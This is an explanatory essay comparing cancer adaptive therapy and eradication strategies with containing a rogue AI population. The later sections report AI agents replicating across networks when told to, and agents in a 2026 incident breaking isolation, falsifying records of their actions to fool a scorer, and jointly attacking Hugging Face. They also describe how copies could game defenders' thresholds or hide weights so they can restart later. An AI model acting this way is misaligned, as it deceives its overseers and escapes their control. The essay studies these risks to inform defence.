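For a tumor like this one, the test should detect resistant cells by the time they reach about 3 percent of the starting tumor size, and sampling should be repeated every two to four weeks. Detection at 1 percent would give more time, but a sample with 400 copies of tumor DNA would contain only about four from resistant cells, too few to measure their growth. Scans 12 weeks apart would be too infrequent, because if resistant cells made up 10 percent of the tumor at one scan, the next scan would come only a day before they reached the tumor's starting size.

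The doctor would also have to estimate how fast the resistant cells would grow without suppression, since the 26-day figure comes from a model and varies between patients. Regular scans are still necessary, because a growing metastasis may release little DNA or resist the drug through a mutation the test does not cover.

If resistant cells are growing at nearly their full rate, sparing sensitive cells only leaves the patient with more cancer. The doctor could then use the maximum dose to kill the sensitive cells or, if another drug works against the resistant cells, switch to that drug while there are still few of them.

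## Why oncology still aims at eradication

Doctors can now cure most patients with some cancers that were once almost always fatal, by trying to kill every cancer cell. Containment cannot cure patients because it leaves the cancer in place. Even supporters of adaptive therapy mostly recommend it only where a cure is unlikely, as *Resistance Management for Cancer* does.

### Cures by combination chemotherapy

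In high-income countries, about 90 percent of children with acute lymphoblastic leukemia, the most common childhood cancer, live at least five years after diagnosis. Five-year survival is close to that for Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells. Most of these patients never relapse, although surviving five years is not the same as being cured. *Stem Cell Theory of Cancer* reports that the cure rate for testicular germ cell tumors rose from about 70 percent in the 1970s to over 90 percent without any new drugs, as doctors learned to use the existing ones better.

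Single drugs rarely eradicated a cancer. According to *Drug Combination in Cancer Treatment*, the first cancer drugs usually helped only until the cancer returned in a resistant form. Doctors had already treated tuberculosis more successfully by combining drugs. In the 1960s they gave children with leukemia four drugs together: vincristine, amethopterin (now called methotrexate), 6-mercaptopurine and prednisone. *Highlights in Resistance Mechanism Pathways for Combination Therapy* credits this treatment, known as VAMP, with changing the view that chemotherapy could not cure cancer.

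*Is it time for a new paradigm for systemic cancer treatment?* traces the push for high doses to the observation that Hodgkin patients who received less chemotherapy were cured less often. Some of them may have received less because they were sicker, but a doctor who can cure most patients has good reason not to experiment with lower doses.

### The Goldie-Coldman argument

Goldie and Coldman's model of resistance helps explain why combinations can cure when single drugs fail. Suppose one cancer cell in a million resists drug A, one in a million resists drug B, and the two kinds of resistance are independent. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* calculates that only about one cell in a trillion resists both. A tumor of a billion cells contains about 1,000 cells that resist A and 1,000 that resist B, so either drug alone will fail. If the patient takes the drugs together,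 each one kills the cells that resist only the other, and the chance that the tumor contains a cell resistant to both is about one in a thousand.

Giving drug A until the tumor returns and then switching to drug B is much less effective. By the time the A-resistant cells have grown back to a billion, about 1,000 of them will also resist B.

Multiplying the two frequencies understates the risk, because a cell that already resists one drug keeps dividing and needs only one more mutation to resist both. If each kind of resistance arises once per million divisions, the chance that a billion-cell tumor contains a clone resistant to both drugs is about 3 percent when no cells die. At the melanoma division and death rates used earlier, the chance is more than 25 percent. Patients with more cancer may therefore need three or more drugs.

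The argument fails if a single mutation can make a cell resistant to both drugs, for example by causing it to pump both of them out. Even if such a mutation arises only once in a billion divisions, the formula used earlier for a single drug gives a billion-cell tumor a 63 percent chance of containing a surviving clone that carries it.

Palmer, Chidley and Sorger (2019), in *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing*, tested the idea on R-CHOP, a five-drug treatment that often cures diffuse large B-cell lymphoma. They traced clones and switched off genes to look for cross-resistance, in which cells that resist one drug also resist others, and found very little. The drugs did not strengthen one another's effects either, so R-CHOP's success does not depend on synergy. If each of five drugs independently spared one cell in 100, together they would spare one in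 ten billion.

Most drug combinations don't cure cancer. Palmer and colleagues call curative treatments uncommon, and Huijben, Boampong and colleagues (*Lessons from oncology*, 2026) write that combinations typically add only limited benefit over single drugs. They suggest that the large human genome may give cancer cells more ways to adapt than most microbes have. Cancer drugs also harm healthy cells, which limits how many a patient can take at once. The record of cures in leukemia and testicular cancer is therefore a strong reason to attempt cure in those diseases, but a much weaker one in metastatic prostate cancer.

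### When a chance of cure is worth taking

Evolutionary theory does not favor containment in every tumor. Hansen and Read (2020), in *Cancer therapy*, compared it with aggressive treatment that sometimes cures. Let p be the chance of cure, L the time a cured patient would live, T_A the time to progression if aggressive treatment fails, and T_C the time to progression under containment. If death follows soon after progression and side effects are negligible, aggressive treatment gives the longer average survival when:

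p × L + (1 − p) × T_A > T_C

Suppose aggressive treatment controls a cancer for one year when it fails to cure it, and containment controls it for three. For a child who could otherwise live another 70 years, aggressive treatment gives more years on average if the chance of cure is above 3 percent. For an old man with five years left, the chance of cure would have to be above 50 percent. Hansen and Read point out that patients may not want to maximize the average. Some would prefer two extra years they could count on to a small chance of many more.

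The choice also affects how researchers should judge a trial. Suppose that aggressive treatment cures 30 percent of patients and fails after one year in the rest, while containment controls every patient's cancer for four years before it progresses. Median progression-free survival is one year with aggressive treatment and four with containment, so a trial that reported only the median would favor containment, even though it cures nobody. Containment would also look far better after three years, but after five years only the aggressively treated group would have any patients free of progression.

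If cure is impossible, the formula depends only on the two times to progression. Containment can still be the worse choice, as in the earlier example of a tumor at a tenth of its carrying capacity with only 10 resistant cells.

### Two-strike therapy

Evolutionary theory also suggests a way to improve the odds of eradication. A small population can die out by chance even if its cells divide slightly more often than they die. At the melanoma rates, each resistant cell's line has a 93 percent chance of eventually dying out. A group of 10 cells has a 48 percent chance of disappearing. For 100 cells, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

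Two-strike therapy, also called extinction therapy, uses drug A to make the tumor very small and then switches to drug B before the cells that resist A have had time to multiply. Doctors normally wait for the tumor to grow back before switching.

Gatenby's group had suggested switching treatments while the tumor was still shrinking. In *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy*, Patil, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that the best time is close to the tumor's smallest size, and that switching a little late is usually better than switching too early. Gatenby's group had assumed that cancer cells grow poorly when very few are left, so a little more treatment could eliminate them, but Patil and colleagues did not make this assumption.

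Their model starts with a million sensitive cells, 100 cells that resist only A and 100 that resist only B. The chance of eradication is:

P = e^(−n)

Here n is the expected number of resistant lineages that survive the switch to B and take hold. These lineages can come from B-resistant cells that A has not yet killed or from new mutations before or after the switch. A 95 percent chance of eradication requires n to be about 0.05.

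Switching early is risky because some B-resistant cells may still be alive. By a rough calculation with the model's default values, ignoring crowding, A has cut the tumor to about 4 percent of its starting size by day 3, but about one B-resistant cell is still alive on average. By day 7 the tumor is near its smallest size, at about 2,000 cells, and the expected number of B-resistant cells is below 0.01. After that, the A-resistant cells multiply, and each division is another chance to become resistant to B as well. Real tumors would take much longer, because the model's cells divide about once a day.

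Predicted success depends heavily on the tumor's size before treatment. With the default values and no crowding, the chance of eradication reaches 95 percent only if the tumor starts with no more than about 7 million cells. With one drug, the limit would be a thousand to ten thousand times lower. In tumors of more than 100 million cells, the chance never exceeds 40 percent. Bozic and colleagues put the smallest tumor a scan can detect at about 63 million cells, so two strikes would work best on tumors still too small to detect.

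These figures may be too pessimistic, because the researchers assumed more resistant cells than they expected a tumor of this size to contain. Robert Noble, who led the study, also hopes that three or more treatments in sequence could eliminate larger tumors, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Unveil New Treatment Strategy That Could Outsmart Cancer* (2026).

Timing the switch to a second drug would be difficult, because a tumor near its smallest size is often undetectable and doctors can recognize the low point only after the tumor has started to regrow. Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, simulated such delays in tumors of about a million cells. The chance of eradication was above 90 percent if doctors switched when the tumor had regrown by 10 percent, and about 80 percent if they waited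 until 150 percent. In another set of simulations, more than 97 percent of failures occurred in tumors that already contained cells resistant to the second drug when doctors switched to it.

If patients can tolerate both drugs at once, combining them may work better than giving them in sequence. Dabi and colleagues found that, without cross-resistance, the combination outperformed the best-timed sequence even when each drug killed half as large a share of sensitive cells as it did in the sequence. With strong cross-resistance, the sequence did better. In one comparison it eradicated 63 percent of tumors, while the combination eradicated 10 percent.

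Patil and colleagues list three small trials of two-strike therapy:

- metastatic rhabdomyosarcoma, a cancer of muscle-like cells that mostly affects children, with chemotherapy (recruiting since 2020)
- metastatic prostate cancer, with hormonal treatments (since 2022)
- metastatic breast cancer, with targeted drugs (since 2024)

All three trials enroll patients with metastatic disease, whose tumors are probably much larger than those for which the model predicts success. The trials may still do better than the model predicts, because each strike can combine drugs. The rhabdomyosarcoma trial also includes adaptive dosing, according to Soboleva and colleagues, so research on containment and eradication overlaps.

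### Medical objections to leaving a tumor in place

The most serious objection is that the remaining tumor can spread. In Browning and colleagues' simulations, this risk made continuous treatment better than AT50. Most patients on adaptive therapy already have metastases, but a new one in the brain or spine can still disable or kill them. Holding the tumor at a smaller size should lower the risk, but it would also weaken the competition against resistant cells.

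A tumor can also cause pain, block an organ or make the patient too weak for further treatment. Hansen and colleagues therefore assume that doctors first shrink the tumor to a size the patient can tolerate and then contain it. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* would exclude patients whose cancer is growing fast and threatening vital organs, because a delay in raising the dose could be dangerous. Continuous treatment has side effects too, and doctors have to weigh these against the tumor's symptoms in each patient. Some patients may feel better with a larger tumor and less drug.

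The surviving sensitive cells can also produce new resistant ones. The usual reply is that competition outweighs this risk once enough resistant cells exist. But a larger population also has more chances to produce mutations that make a cell more aggressive or more likely to spread without making it resistant, and the reply does not cover those.

These objections, and the lack of direct evidence for competitive release in patients, would matter even if every hospital were willing to offer adaptive therapy. The breast cancer primer, which Gatenby co-wrote, calls it a "hypothesis-generating concept" in metastatic breast cancer and notes that guidelines still support the maximum tolerated dose in many metastatic settings.

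Heavy use of an antibiotic today can make it useless for future patients, because resistant bacteria can spread to other people. This added reason for restraint does not apply to cancer drugs, since resistance in a tumor almost always ends with that patient, as Huijben and colleagues point out. An oncologist therefore needs to ask only which treatment is best for the current patient.

### Barriers that would remain if containment worked

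The way drugs reach the market would also slow the use of adaptive therapy, even if it were clearly better. Companies usually test a cancer drug by giving it continuously until the disease progresses, as in the phase III trial of abiraterone, and guidelines and insurers tend to follow the schedule tested. Hansen and Read note that a containment strategy must match or beat this standard, often on progression-free survival, which can count planned regrowth as failure.

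A company also has little reason to pay for a trial that could halve the use of its drug. A Dutch university hospital and an academic trials group sponsor ANZadapt, with support from the Anticancer Fund. Health insurers and public health systems have more reason to pay for such research, because they would save money if the trial succeeded.

The US Food and Drug Administration has begun to move away from the maximum tolerated dose for reasons unrelated to competition between cells. Its Project Optimus, which started in 2021, encourages companies to compare several doses before approval instead of settling on the highest one patients can tolerate. The goal is a better standard dose, which patients would normally still take continuously. The project does not require companies to test treatment breaks, but it could still help research on adaptive therapy by producing better data on the effects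 of lower doses.

In their 2025 analysis of how adaptive therapy might enter routine care, Soboleva and colleagues describe the difficulty of gaining doctors' trust. Doctors rely mainly on randomized trials, but trials of adaptive therapy can't begin without their support, and until then most of the evidence comes from models and laboratory work. Many doctors have little experience with mathematical models and little time to work with the people who build them, and they may resist outsiders' advice on how to treat their patients. The researchers suggest involving doctors, nurses, insurers, regulators and patient groups early, and simulating how many extra tests a hospital could handle.

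Some of this caution is justified. Huijben and colleagues argue that medical practice should change only after large randomized trials show positive results, and adaptive therapy does not yet have such results. Better communication can help researchers run these trials, but it is not a substitute for positive results.

Monitoring affects both how well containment works and how widely doctors can use it. Frequent tests might keep a tumor within its limit, but a hospital may not have the scanners or staff to do them. Soboleva and colleagues say that doctors usually scan a tumor before treatment, again after 6 to 12 weeks, and then every three months. Patients on adaptive therapy may need more tests and longer consultations. Lower spending on drugs could cover the cost, but patients who pay part of the bill could face higher charges for tests while the insurer keeps most of the savings. Monitoring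 is easier in prostate cancer because doctors can measure PSA with a blood test, and the Anticancer Fund supports ANZadapt partly because it sees no major hurdle to clinical use.

Patients may find it strange to stop a drug that is working, or to let a tumor grow on purpose. Soboleva and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no study had yet examined whether patients would accept adaptive therapy. Thousands of people have joined trials of treatment breaks, but they may be more open to the idea than other patients.

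Two-strike therapy could raise the opposite worry. Patil and colleagues expect some patients and doctors to hesitate before starting a new treatment while the current one still seems to work. A patient whose scans look clear would have to accept new side effects to kill undetected cells, and might give up a drug that would have kept working for months.

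## Whether AI copies that evade detection pay a cost

Containing a tumor makes sense only if drug-sensitive cells hold back resistant ones. The same reasoning might apply to a rogue AI population, meaning copies of an AI system that run and reproduce outside anyone's authorized control. Such copies might spread across computers without the owners' knowledge. If defenders remove every copy they find, the remaining copies will mostly be ones the search missed, and they can spread to the computers the others occupied. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) compares this to a relapse after chemotherapy.

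"Rogue replication", in which autonomous AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, is still hypothetical. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the scenario under that name in 2024.

A copy is detectable if defenders' usual methods find it and evasive if they miss it. Detectable copies could suppress evasive ones, as Gatenby's group hoped sensitive cells would suppress resistant ones, only if both kinds need the same scarce resource and compete for it rather than cooperate. Evasion does not strictly have to reduce growth, because crowding alone can slow resistant cells in the tumor models. But unless evasion reduces growth, evasive copies would not become a smaller share of the population when defenders hold back.

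### Measured ability to replicate

In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. They cover the steps replication would require: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) out of a secure system, installing them on new computers, and staying there. The five models tested could rent computers from cloud providers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with the identity checks that companies run on new customers. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat.

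RepliBench tests the steps of self-replication separately, partly on simulated services. A model that fails some of them probably can't replicate on its own, but UK AISI does not claim that a model that passes them all could. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that success on simplified replication tasks rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in about two years. AISI cautioned that an attempt in real conditions would still be unlikely to succeed.

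In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence by telling a model to break into another computer and install a working AI system there. The Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

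| Model | What it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model | 12 of 36 (33%) |

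In another experiment, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a computer in Canada. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India.

The target computers were much easier to break into than most real ones. Each had a single, simple weakness and no defenses, and the researchers had arranged for every copy to find the next target. They also measured only whether a model can replicate when told to, not whether it would try without being told.

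A population grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one successor before defenders remove it. At a success rate of 33 percent, a copy needs about three attempts to replace itself, and at 6 percent it needs about 17. Nobody tried to remove the copies in these experiments, so the results don't show how many attempts a copy would get or whether hiding would reduce that number.

Anthropic tested smaller models that might run on household devices. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps of self-replication but struggled with the full sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests with some of the security removed. Anthropic warned that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026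 if they kept improving at the same rate.

### Whether evasiveness is inherited

Removing detectable AI copies would favor evasion, as a drug favors resistance, only if evasive copies produced evasive successors. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes that a program's descendants cannot evolve if it copies itself perfectly, because perfect copying produces no variation. Research on AI replication has so far mostly involved copying weights, which should give every copy the same abilities.

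If all the copies were identical, those that survived a search might have done so only because they were on computers that nobody inspects. Any new copies they made on better-guarded computers would be as easy to find as the ones already removed. The survivors could still spread to the computers that had been cleared, but the search would not have made the population harder to detect.

Copies could diverge in other ways. Cadotte notes that a successor can inherit code, instructions and working notes as well as weights, and may modify any of them. A rogue population could also include models from different developers.

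Researchers disagree about how soon AI systems will evolve in this sense. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that AI evolution will differ radically from biological evolution, and notes that humans will at first decide which systems get computing power. The title of an article by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, cited in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), calls evolvable AI "not yet a Darwinian threat." Cadotte's results are mathematical and do not show that any AI population is evolving outside human control.

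### Computing power, money and access

AI copies would need computers to run on, a way to get into them, and perhaps money to rent more. A resource can be hard to obtain without copies having to compete for it. For example, whether one copy passes a cloud provider's identity check doesn't affect the others' chances of passing. Copies would, however, compete for computers they can break into, because once one copy occupies a computer, the others can't use it or have to share its processor.

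Whether such computers are scarce depends on the size of the model. In Air and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.6-27B ran on one data-center processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the larger Qwen model needed two. These processors are expensive, and their owners have good reason to monitor them. Copies of a large model might therefore run short of computers while their population was still fairly small.

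Models small enough to run on household devices would have far more room to spread. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic expects self-replicating systems to spread slowly, using plentiful and poorly secured computers. Suppose copies occupy 10,000 of a million suitable devices. If growth slows in proportion to crowding, as in the Lotka-Volterra equations, evasive copies would grow at 99 percent of their full rate, so containment would gain almost no time.

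Money might not limit the copies much either. If they could earn or steal enough to rent computers, a small population would use only a tiny share of those available, and one copy's spending would hardly affect another's. Nobody appears to have measured how many computers a rogue population could use, so any claim that its members would compete for them is conjecture.

### What hiding might cost

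To avoid detection, an AI copy might use only part of a computer's processing power, contact other computers less often, or stay away from computers that are closely watched. Each of these would probably make it copy itself more slowly.

Suppose detectable copies double every 10 days when nobody removes them, and evasive copies double every 15 days. By the formula used earlier for drug resistance, the cost of evasion is one third. If defenders did nothing for 60 days and the copies had plenty of room, detectable copies would multiply 64-fold and evasive copies 16-fold. The evasive share of a mostly detectable population would fall by nearly three quarters, even though the number of evasive copies had grown.

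These doubling times are invented, and no published study appears to have measured how much evading detection actually slows copying. The slowdown could be close to zero. A cancer cell that relies on efflux pumps has to keep making them, and so do its descendants. With software, most of the effort may go into finding a way to avoid detection, which other copies can then use without repeating the work.

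An incident in July 2026 showed how quickly AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own, can share a technique. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test that required them to break into software through a particular weakness. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

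On July 9, one agent announced that it could falsify part of the record of its own actions and shared the means to do it. By the end of the day, at least 30 agents had falsified records, though a few had worked out how to do it independently. The investigators eventually found falsified entries in the records of at least 96 of about 1,300 agents. At least a dozen agents had helped develop the techniques, and some had crashed or disabled themselves while doing so. Agents that adopted the finished technique avoided most of that work.

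This is evidence that a concealment technique can spread within hours, but not that it would keep a rogue copy hidden. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer they wrongly believed would read their records. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people.

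Sharing a technique also would not remove the continuing drawbacks of using it. A copy that limits itself to a tenth of a processor runs slowly even if it learned to do so from another copy. Messages can also expose the copies that send them. In the OpenAI incident, the investigators used the agents' messages to reconstruct what the agents had done. A copy that avoided all contact might stay hidden longer but would not learn what others had discovered. Whether this would slow it much is conjecture.

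If copies share techniques, detectable ones could become evasive much more easily than sensitive cells become resistant, because a copy might only need to receive a file. If this happened often, containment could fail sooner than elimination, as in the earlier tumor model.

### Rivalry between malicious programs

Malware is the closest observed case of harmful programs competing for computers. In 2004, versions of the Netsky worm deleted two rival worms, Mydoom and Bagle, from the computers they infected. Mirai, which took over large numbers of cameras and routers in 2016, also removed other malware from them. Programs that secretly mine cryptocurrency often shut down competing miners, which would otherwise use the same processor.

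Like Connell's barnacles, malicious programs can keep competitors out of the space they occupy, at least when rival groups of people write them to do so. Copies of AI systems from different developers might do the same, but nobody has observed this.

Even then, competition might not hold evasive copies back. A program can deliberately remove only the rivals it can find, and a copy that hides well from defenders might also hide from other copies. Detectable copies would be easier targets, so competition could help the evasive ones. But detectable copies could still slow a hidden rival without finding it, by using most of a shared processor.

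### Cooperation in the July 2026 incident

The OpenAI agents mostly helped one another. About 700 of the 1,200 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. At the attack's peak, over 90 percent of the 533 agents then using the message board took part. Wijk and colleagues also found agents running experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test, because the results might help others.

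Cooperation sometimes broke down. Agents ignored requests to leave shared files alone, and one complained that another had replaced its work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of a single internal OpenAI model. Copies of one model may cooperate more readily than programs written by rival groups, and a rogue population could easily consist of such copies. One researcher also told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations.

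The incident is weaker evidence about what copies would do if computers were scarce. OpenAI gave each agent its own computing environment and a budget, so an agent could help another without losing its place to run. Many of the agents that took risks for the group believed they had already failed their own task or had little budget left. The investigators also used AI agents to read most of the records, and warned that those agents might have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

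Containment depends on detectable copies slowing the growth of evasive ones, but cooperation between the two groups could reverse this effect. Viossat and Noble's proof rules out that possibility by assumption. Cadotte shows mathematically that two groups of AI copies can each die out alone but grow when each helps the other reproduce. Suppose defenders remove copies so quickly that each leaves only 0.8 successors on average. If there are equally many detectable and evasive copies, and help from the other group adds 0.3 successors per copy, each leaves 1.1 and both groups grow by 10 percent per generation. Removing the detectable copies would then make the evasive ones die out.

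Copies that share a goal can still compete, because two copies running on the same processor slow each other down. They might avoid this by spreading out over different computers, or a detectable copy might give up its processor time to an evasive one.

Researchers could measure these effects without building a dangerous AI system. They could put simple programs that stand in for detectable and evasive copies on an isolated network with a fixed number of computers, then compare how fast the evasive ones spread alone and when mixed with detectable ones. De Roode and colleagues made the same comparison with malaria parasites in mice. The experiment could show how crowding and a given disadvantage from hiding together affect spread, but not whether real AI copies would have that disadvantage or choose to cooperate.

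## Containment or elimination of a persistent rogue AI population

If removing detectable AI copies mainly makes room for evasive ones, defenders might leave some detectable copies running, as adaptive therapy leaves some drug-sensitive cells alive. This idea is an extrapolation from cancer research and does not appear to be an established proposal in AI safety. Cadotte comes close, warning that a safeguard can shrink an AI population while changing which lineages survive, but recommends instead that developers verify limits on copying before they deploy a system.

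### Two meanings of containment

Adaptive therapy contains a tumor instead of trying to eliminate it, whereas computer security responders usually stop an intrusion from spreading or doing more damage and then remove it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, applies this sequence to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. A rogue system may survive while it is contained, but responders have to neutralize it before they lift the restrictions, because the threat could otherwise return at nearly its original strength.

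In security containment, responders accept that some copies will survive because they cannot find or reach them all. This approach can make sense even if AI copies never compete, because it does not depend on some copies suppressing others. The cancer evidence is relevant only to the more unusual idea of deliberately sparing copies that responders could remove.

Gruetzemacher also considers indefinite containment, in which authorities restore electric power after an incident but leave computer networks disconnected. A rogue AI would probably stay quiet, and the temptation to reconnect everything would be strong. Gruetzemacher thinks authorities would be unlikely to keep the networks off unless the incident had come close to an existential catastrophe.

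### Conficker and other botnets

The Conficker worm illustrates how containment works against software that defenders cannot fully remove. It began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 and linked them into a botnet, a network of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. Every day, each infected computer tried to contact 250 internet domains that it generated with a formula. The worm's author could send new instructions by registering any one of them, so defenders had to block all 250.

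The Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers, blocked most of the domains that earlier versions of the Conficker worm generated. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how the worm's author responded in February 2009 with a new version that generated 50,000 domains a day. Nearly a million computers upgraded to it despite the group's efforts. The group had less than three weeks to arrange with more than 100 countries to block these domains, and it largely succeeded.

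Even brief lapses were costly. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that in April 2009 the upgraded computers received a program that sold fake antivirus software. Nearly a million people bought it for $50 to $100 each.

ICANN (2010), the organization that coordinates internet domain names, called the blocking effort a period of "containment". The computers stayed infected, but the malware's author could no longer use most of them. The Working Group considered cutting off the author's access its biggest success and not cleaning the computers its biggest failure.

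The number of Conficker infections fell slowly. Dark Reading's *Conficker Showdown* estimated around 6 million infected computers in the months after April 2009, and its *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* still reported well over 6 million in April 2010. In early 2011, at least 4 million internet addresses were still trying to connect, according to SecurityWeek. Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million computers remained infected in 2014, years after the attackers had abandoned the worm.

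In the typical country Asghari and colleagues studied, infections fell by 37 percent a year once the decline began. At that rate, a 99 percent reduction takes about ten years. Countries with national centers for cleaning infected computers did no better than others. They suggest that some internet providers may have considered the neutralized worm too small a threat to act on. Successful containment can therefore weaken the motive to eliminate the remaining infections.

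The leftover infections did not keep other malware out. About 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more recent and more serious botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records. That overlap is large, since each infected only a small share of broadband customers. Several computers can share an address, so the true overlap may be smaller, and a day-by-day comparison of addresses gave 6 percent. An inactive worm also uses little of a computer's capacity, so this is weak evidence about copies that compete for processors, but it does show that a computer left infected can remain open to other infections.

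Attackers can also regain control after defenders seize a botnet's control system, because the infected computers keep waiting for instructions. Asghari and colleagues describe the effort against GameoverZeus as a tug of war more than a definitive takedown. Police in several countries seized the servers of another botnet, Emotet, in January 2021, but it returned that November with the help of computers infected with TrickBot, another malicious program.

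### RAND's study of technical options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, examines much more drastic measures. It assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. It covers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

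| Option | Intended effect | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear detonations in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI depends on | Buildings shield electronics, and other countries might respond with nuclear weapons |
| Internet shutdown | Copies can no longer spread or coordinate easily | The internet has many alternative routes, and essential services depend on it |
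| "Hunter/killer" AI | A specialized AI finds and removes the rogue one | It may need so much independence that people lose control of it too |
| "Digital vermin" | Self-copying programs use up the computing power the rogue AI needs | The rogue AI might outcompete or remove them |

Vermeer estimates that producing a strong electromagnetic pulse over even the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. An internet shutdown would contain the AI but not eradicate it, and people would then have to organize the eradication without the internet. Vermeer considers the two AI tools more promising but highly speculative, and concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable.

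Digital vermin are the closest of these options to adaptive therapy, because they would suppress the rogue AI through competition. But defenders would introduce the competitors instead of sparing rogue copies. One weakness of sparing copies is that a small rogue population leaves most computers free, but vermin could fill those computers.

Suppose 10,000 rogue copies are spreading among a million suitable devices, and their growth slows in proportion to crowding. To halve the copies' growth rate, the vermin would have to occupy about 490,000 other devices, which would be one of the larger malware infections on record. Vermeer compares releasing the vermin to introducing an invasive pest. A built-in kill switch would let people remove the vermin afterward, but the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it first.

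Gruetzemacher would use such tools after the initial emergency, to help neutralize an AI that responders had already contained. Competition takes time to work, whereas cutting off power or network access works immediately.

### Applying the conditions for adaptive therapy

Adaptive therapy makes sense when doctors cannot eliminate a tumor, the patient can live with what remains, and tests can track it. It also relies on cancer cells being unable to plan.

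A rogue AI population could meet the first condition. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of modestly capable agents, spread across cloud servers and household devices, that would be hard to eradicate because they are everywhere and keep copying themselves. New escapes could also sustain a population that would otherwise die out. In one of Cadotte's models, each rogue copy leaves an average of b successors per generation, with b below 1, while F new copies escape from authorized systems. The population then settles at:

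U = F / (1 − b)

If b is 0.8 and 10 copies escape per generation, the population settles at 50, even though the descendants of every escaped copy eventually die out. Preventing nine of every ten escapes would reduce it to 5. Sparing detectable copies would not prevent any escapes, and it would raise b for the spared copies. If defenders cannot eliminate a population because new copies keep escaping, that is not a reason to spare it.

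The second condition is harder to meet. Doctors can often judge how large a tumor a patient can live with, but the harm from a rogue AI population depends more on what the copies do than on how many there are. One copy inside a hospital's network could do more damage than a thousand idle ones, so there may be no safe number of copies.

The risk would also fall on different people. A patient on adaptive therapy accepts a larger tumor in the hope of living longer. According to ASU News' *From food crops to cancer clinics* (2024), adaptive therapy draws on methods farmers use against insect pests. Farmers who leave some insects alive likewise risk their own crop. Spared AI copies, however, would run on other people's computers. Defenders would have to leave those owners exposed, perhaps without telling them, since an owner who knew would probably remove the copy.

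Measurement would be difficult too. Estimates of Conficker's size in 2009 ranged from about 200,000 addresses, which one company observed in part of the network over 24 hours, to 9 million infected computers, according to eWEEK. Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* explains that counting addresses can overstate the total, because one computer may use several, or understate it, because a whole company may share one. And Conficker was relatively easy to measure, because infected computers regularly contacted domains that the defenders controlled.

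Defenders could look for AI copies that their usual methods miss by inspecting a random sample of devices much more thoroughly. But if a million devices held 100 evasive copies, inspecting 10,000 devices would find only one on average. Finding one copy would not show whether competition was slowing the growth of the evasive copies, which defenders would need to know to justify sparing the copies they can detect. Even identifying who or what was responsible could take time. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, attribution emerged as a key need.

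### A population that can learn the rule

A tumor cannot foresee what the doctor will do next. Under AT50, sensitive cells regrow whenever the drug stops, but they cannot prepare for its return or choose to stay just below the starting level to keep the doctor from restarting it.

AI copies might work out the defenders' rule and plan around it. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares AI agents to bacterial colonies, but says the analogy fails because agents can reason about the future, and also compares them to insurgents. If defenders removed copies only after counting more than 10,000, the detectable copies could stay just below that number and use the time to steal money or develop better ways to hide. Some evasive copies could even let defenders find them so that the count looked reassuring. Defenders could keep the threshold secret or change it at random, but the copies might still infer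 from experience that a small population is safe.

Gruetzemacher describes how an AI could, before being cut off, split its weights among many household devices and leave behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds signs in the news that authorities are relaxing their restrictions, it reassembles the AI and restarts it. Adaptive therapy deliberately relaxes treatment again and again, so containment modeled on it would give a hidden copy like this repeated chances to restart.

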